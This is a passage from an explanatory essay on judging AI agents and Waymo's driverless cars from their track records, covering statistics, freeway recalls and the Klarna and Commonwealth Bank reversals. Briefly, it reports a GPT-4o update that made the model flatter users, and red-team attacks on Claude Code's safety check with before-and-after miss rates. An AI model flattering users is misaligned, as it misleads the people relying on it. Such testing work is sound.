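| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
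| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions that match on kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery.

What an agent can do therefore depends partly on who delegates the work. Even if the finance manager has a good record with an agent, a new assistant who gives it the same kind of work may get much worse results. Professional background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

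Part of the gap between novices and others may come from how Anthropic measured it. Claude rated expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify, and a user who asks for tests is also more likely to have a transcript that shows passing tests. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require such evidence. But Claude rated each user from the same transcript that showed how the session went, and a user whose session goes badly may look less expert.

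The verified rates also differ from ordinary success rates, because someone may get a working program and close the window without confirming that it worked. Anthropic couldn't see what happened afterwards, including whether anyone used the program. The firm's manager would face the opposite problem with the two zero balances, where the transcript looked like a success but the books were wrong.

The share of sessions spent fixing faulty code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. The agent could have become more reliable, but a change in what people use it for could also explain the fall. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the same period, and adding sessions of other kinds lowers the share spent on repairs even if just as much code is faulty.

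### Waymo's 271 million miles

The performance of driverless taxis is much better documented than that of office agents, because the important failures are hard to overlook and the law requires companies to report them. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

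| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

The counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it. Nearly half were front-to-rear crashes, for which the improvement was much smaller than for intersection crashes.

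Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also weighted the human crash rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it could not adjust for the time of day. The human average covers the drivers now on the road, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the reduction would be smaller in a comparison with only sober, attentive drivers.

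The percentage reduction also depends on the human baseline. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo's own crash rates in the two cities were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The result has been stable. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% for the first 220 million miles, up to the end of March. The two figures cover mostly the same miles, so they would be similar even if the latest quarter had been rather different. Still, if human crash rates stayed about the same, the reduction over the newest 50 million miles must have been around 80% to 85% for both figures to round to 82%.

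### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety, depending on what one wants to show. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the public used them.

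*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's best-known figure. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average at the time. This is the 3/*n* rule with miles in place of tasks. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

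Waymo's total is now just short of 275 million miles, but that doesn't settle the question of deaths. The calculation assumes no deaths, and one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, while two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the distance still too short for a meaningful comparison. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, and this combined category has about three crashes against an expected 58, a 95% reduction.

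Measuring the rate of less severe outcomes takes far less driving because they are more common. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car that drove 800,000 miles without one would show with the same confidence that its rate was lower than theirs. Similarly, a firm can learn within months how often an agent mislabels an expense, but may need decades to learn how often it makes a mistake that loses a client.

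Waymo could collect most of its evidence only once its service was running. It uses simulation, engineering analysis and other tests to decide whether a new version of its software is ready, and later uses the crash record to check those methods. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen that companies would need other evidence before release.

### Closed freeways

All of these results are for ordinary streets. Waymo leaves freeways, where the service had problems, out of the comparison because its cars haven't driven enough miles on them.

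Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into stretches closed for construction, six times in Phoenix in April and seven times in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed, and that in the San Francisco area the software either prioritised avoiding another hazard or failed to recognise that it was in a construction zone.

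Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned that a car might continue through a freeway construction zone at speed. The cars returned to freeways in Phoenix in late July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Gizmodo quotes Waymo as saying that the service would include areas with construction, after software updates meant to improve how the cars handled them.

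On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it from 11 November until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets, the second halt that year. Its cars still run on ordinary streets.

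Neither the record on streets nor the ban is wrong, because a crash record can't contain a failure that hasn't yet led to a crash. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. A car that blocks an intersection or delays an ambulance may do harm without touching another vehicle.

Miles are also the wrong unit for this kind of failure. Suppose a car meets one closed construction zone in every 100,000 miles of freeway and drives into all of them. Its failure rate per mile is tiny, but it fails every time it faces the task. Judging the repair would require knowing how many closures the cars met between July and November and how many they handled correctly, and Waymo's crash data don't include those counts. The same problem arises in office work, where an agent that reconciles hundreds of accounts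 a month may meet a disputed invoice only twice a year.

Flooded roads are another example. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an earlier recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, because a car that detected standing water on a faster road might slow down without stopping. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from roads where such flooding was more likely. A company can restrict a service in this way only after it learns the condition under which the service fails, and Waymo learned this from real incidents, both with flooding and later with freeway construction.

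### When an update ends a record

A track record applies to a particular version of a system. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes (in a discussion reproduced in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Waymo argues that smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. The total is good evidence about Waymo's process for improving its cars, but weaker evidence about the next version it releases.

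A developer can change an AI system overnight for every customer at once, whereas an accountant usually changes slowly and in ways a manager can see. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

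Performance can change even when the model doesn't. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic later wrote that its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer who kept records by model name would have had no reason to start a new one, because the name had not changed.

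An update can improve a system on average and still cause new failures. In 2026 the safety company Apollo Research tested the automatic check in Claude Code with invented attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the check. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but a user who relied on the old version to stop one particular kind of attack could have been worse off.

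Evidence about AI systems can also be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's agent Codex, published on 7 August, used the versions available on 17 July. Anthropic notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of the relevant Codex feature the week before publication, which could change the results.

Restarting an agent's record from zero after an update is the strict response, but it discards a lot of useful evidence, since most updates probably leave performance on most tasks unchanged. Suppose an agent's record implies a failure rate of 0.5%, and the manager thinks there is one chance in ten that an update has raised it to 10% on foreign-currency reconciliations. The expected failure rate on those reconciliations is then 1.45%, of which 1 percentage point comes from the possibility that the update made the agent worse.

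If the agent now does 30 of these reconciliations without an error, the chance that the update did such damage falls from 10% to about 0.5%. A short test after each update can therefore rule out a large deterioration and let the manager keep most of the old record. The test is much less useful for ruling out a small deterioration. If the feared error rate is 2% instead of 10%, the same 30 successes lower the chance only from 10% to about 6.6%. The 10% starting chance is also a guess, and the manager has to test the right kind of task. Waymo's July update was supposed to deal with construction zones, so in that case people knew what to test.

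### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies replaced customer service work with AI and later changed course. Both had deployment records when they made their decisions, and their mistakes came more from what they inferred from those records than from a lack of data.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and got their answer in under two minutes instead of eleven. In May 2025, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people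 again so that customers could always reach a person.

Equal satisfaction doesn't show that Klarna's assistant was as good as people at the same work, because the two probably dealt with different questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 80% with hard ones, while the assistant satisfies 80% with easy questions. If the assistant takes the easy questions and people take the hard ones, both score 80%, although people would have done better on the easy ones. Even a sample much larger than 2.3 million conversations wouldn't reveal this. Klarna would have had to send some customers to a person or the assistant at random and compare the results for each type of question.

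A month was also too short to learn whether dissatisfied customers would leave, and an average satisfaction score hides the few people with a serious problem who can't get past the assistant to a human. Klarna hasn't published results by type of question, so nobody outside the company can say how much each of these mattered.

Klarna's reversal was only partial. It kept the assistant, which it estimated in late 2025 was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff, and gave customers the option of reaching a person. This is closer to changing how work is divided between AI and people than to giving up on AI.

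Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision and let the affected staff keep their jobs. It apologised and admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business.

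Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts, since 2,000 calls a week divided among 45 people is about 44 calls each, or one every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. Unless the calls were very long or the jobs included much other work, the AI would have had to save many more than 2,000 calls a week to make 45 people unnecessary.

The bank also needed to know how many calls would have come in without the AI. If a system answers 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more calls than before, staff have more work, even if every answer is right. Some customers may also call again because the system didn't help them, and a count of answered calls includes both attempts. The bank could have watched waiting times and overtime for a few months before deciding on the jobs.

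Both companies misjudged how much of their staff's work the AI had taken over, but neither case shows that the AI gave many wrong answers. Klarna's assistant may have answered most questions well, and Commonwealth Bank's system may really have handled 2,000 calls. Similarly, in the law firm, an agent that gets every reconciliation right might still leave an accountant to phone clients about disputed costs.

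### Whose results become public

Anthropic and Waymo published the most detailed records in this section, and both sell the systems they describe. Waymo has less choice about what to reveal because it must report crashes to the regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers can't read most of the sessions they study, so they rely on Claude to classify them. Outsiders can't check the classifications either.

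Even complete records cover only the work that people chose to hand over. Of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for software developers, nearly half were in software engineering, where tests catch many errors. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, a figure that Anthropic considers an upper limit. A good record under these conditions is weak evidence of how well agents would do irreversible work with nobody watching. If a manager gave the agent from the earlier cost example only dollar reconciliations, its record would show 99% success, although it gets only 61% of the foreign-currency ones right. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars likewise drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

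Publicised failures have the opposite bias. Suppose 1,000 companies replace some staff with AI and 50 of them regret it. If newspapers report ten of the failures and five of the successes, two thirds of the cases a reader hears about are failures, although the true share is 5%. Companies' own announcements would give the opposite impression. Cases like Klarna's can therefore show how such a decision goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

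Many mistakes probably never become public. Commonwealth Bank's did because union members answering the phones could see the calls coming in, and their union could take the dispute to a tribunal.
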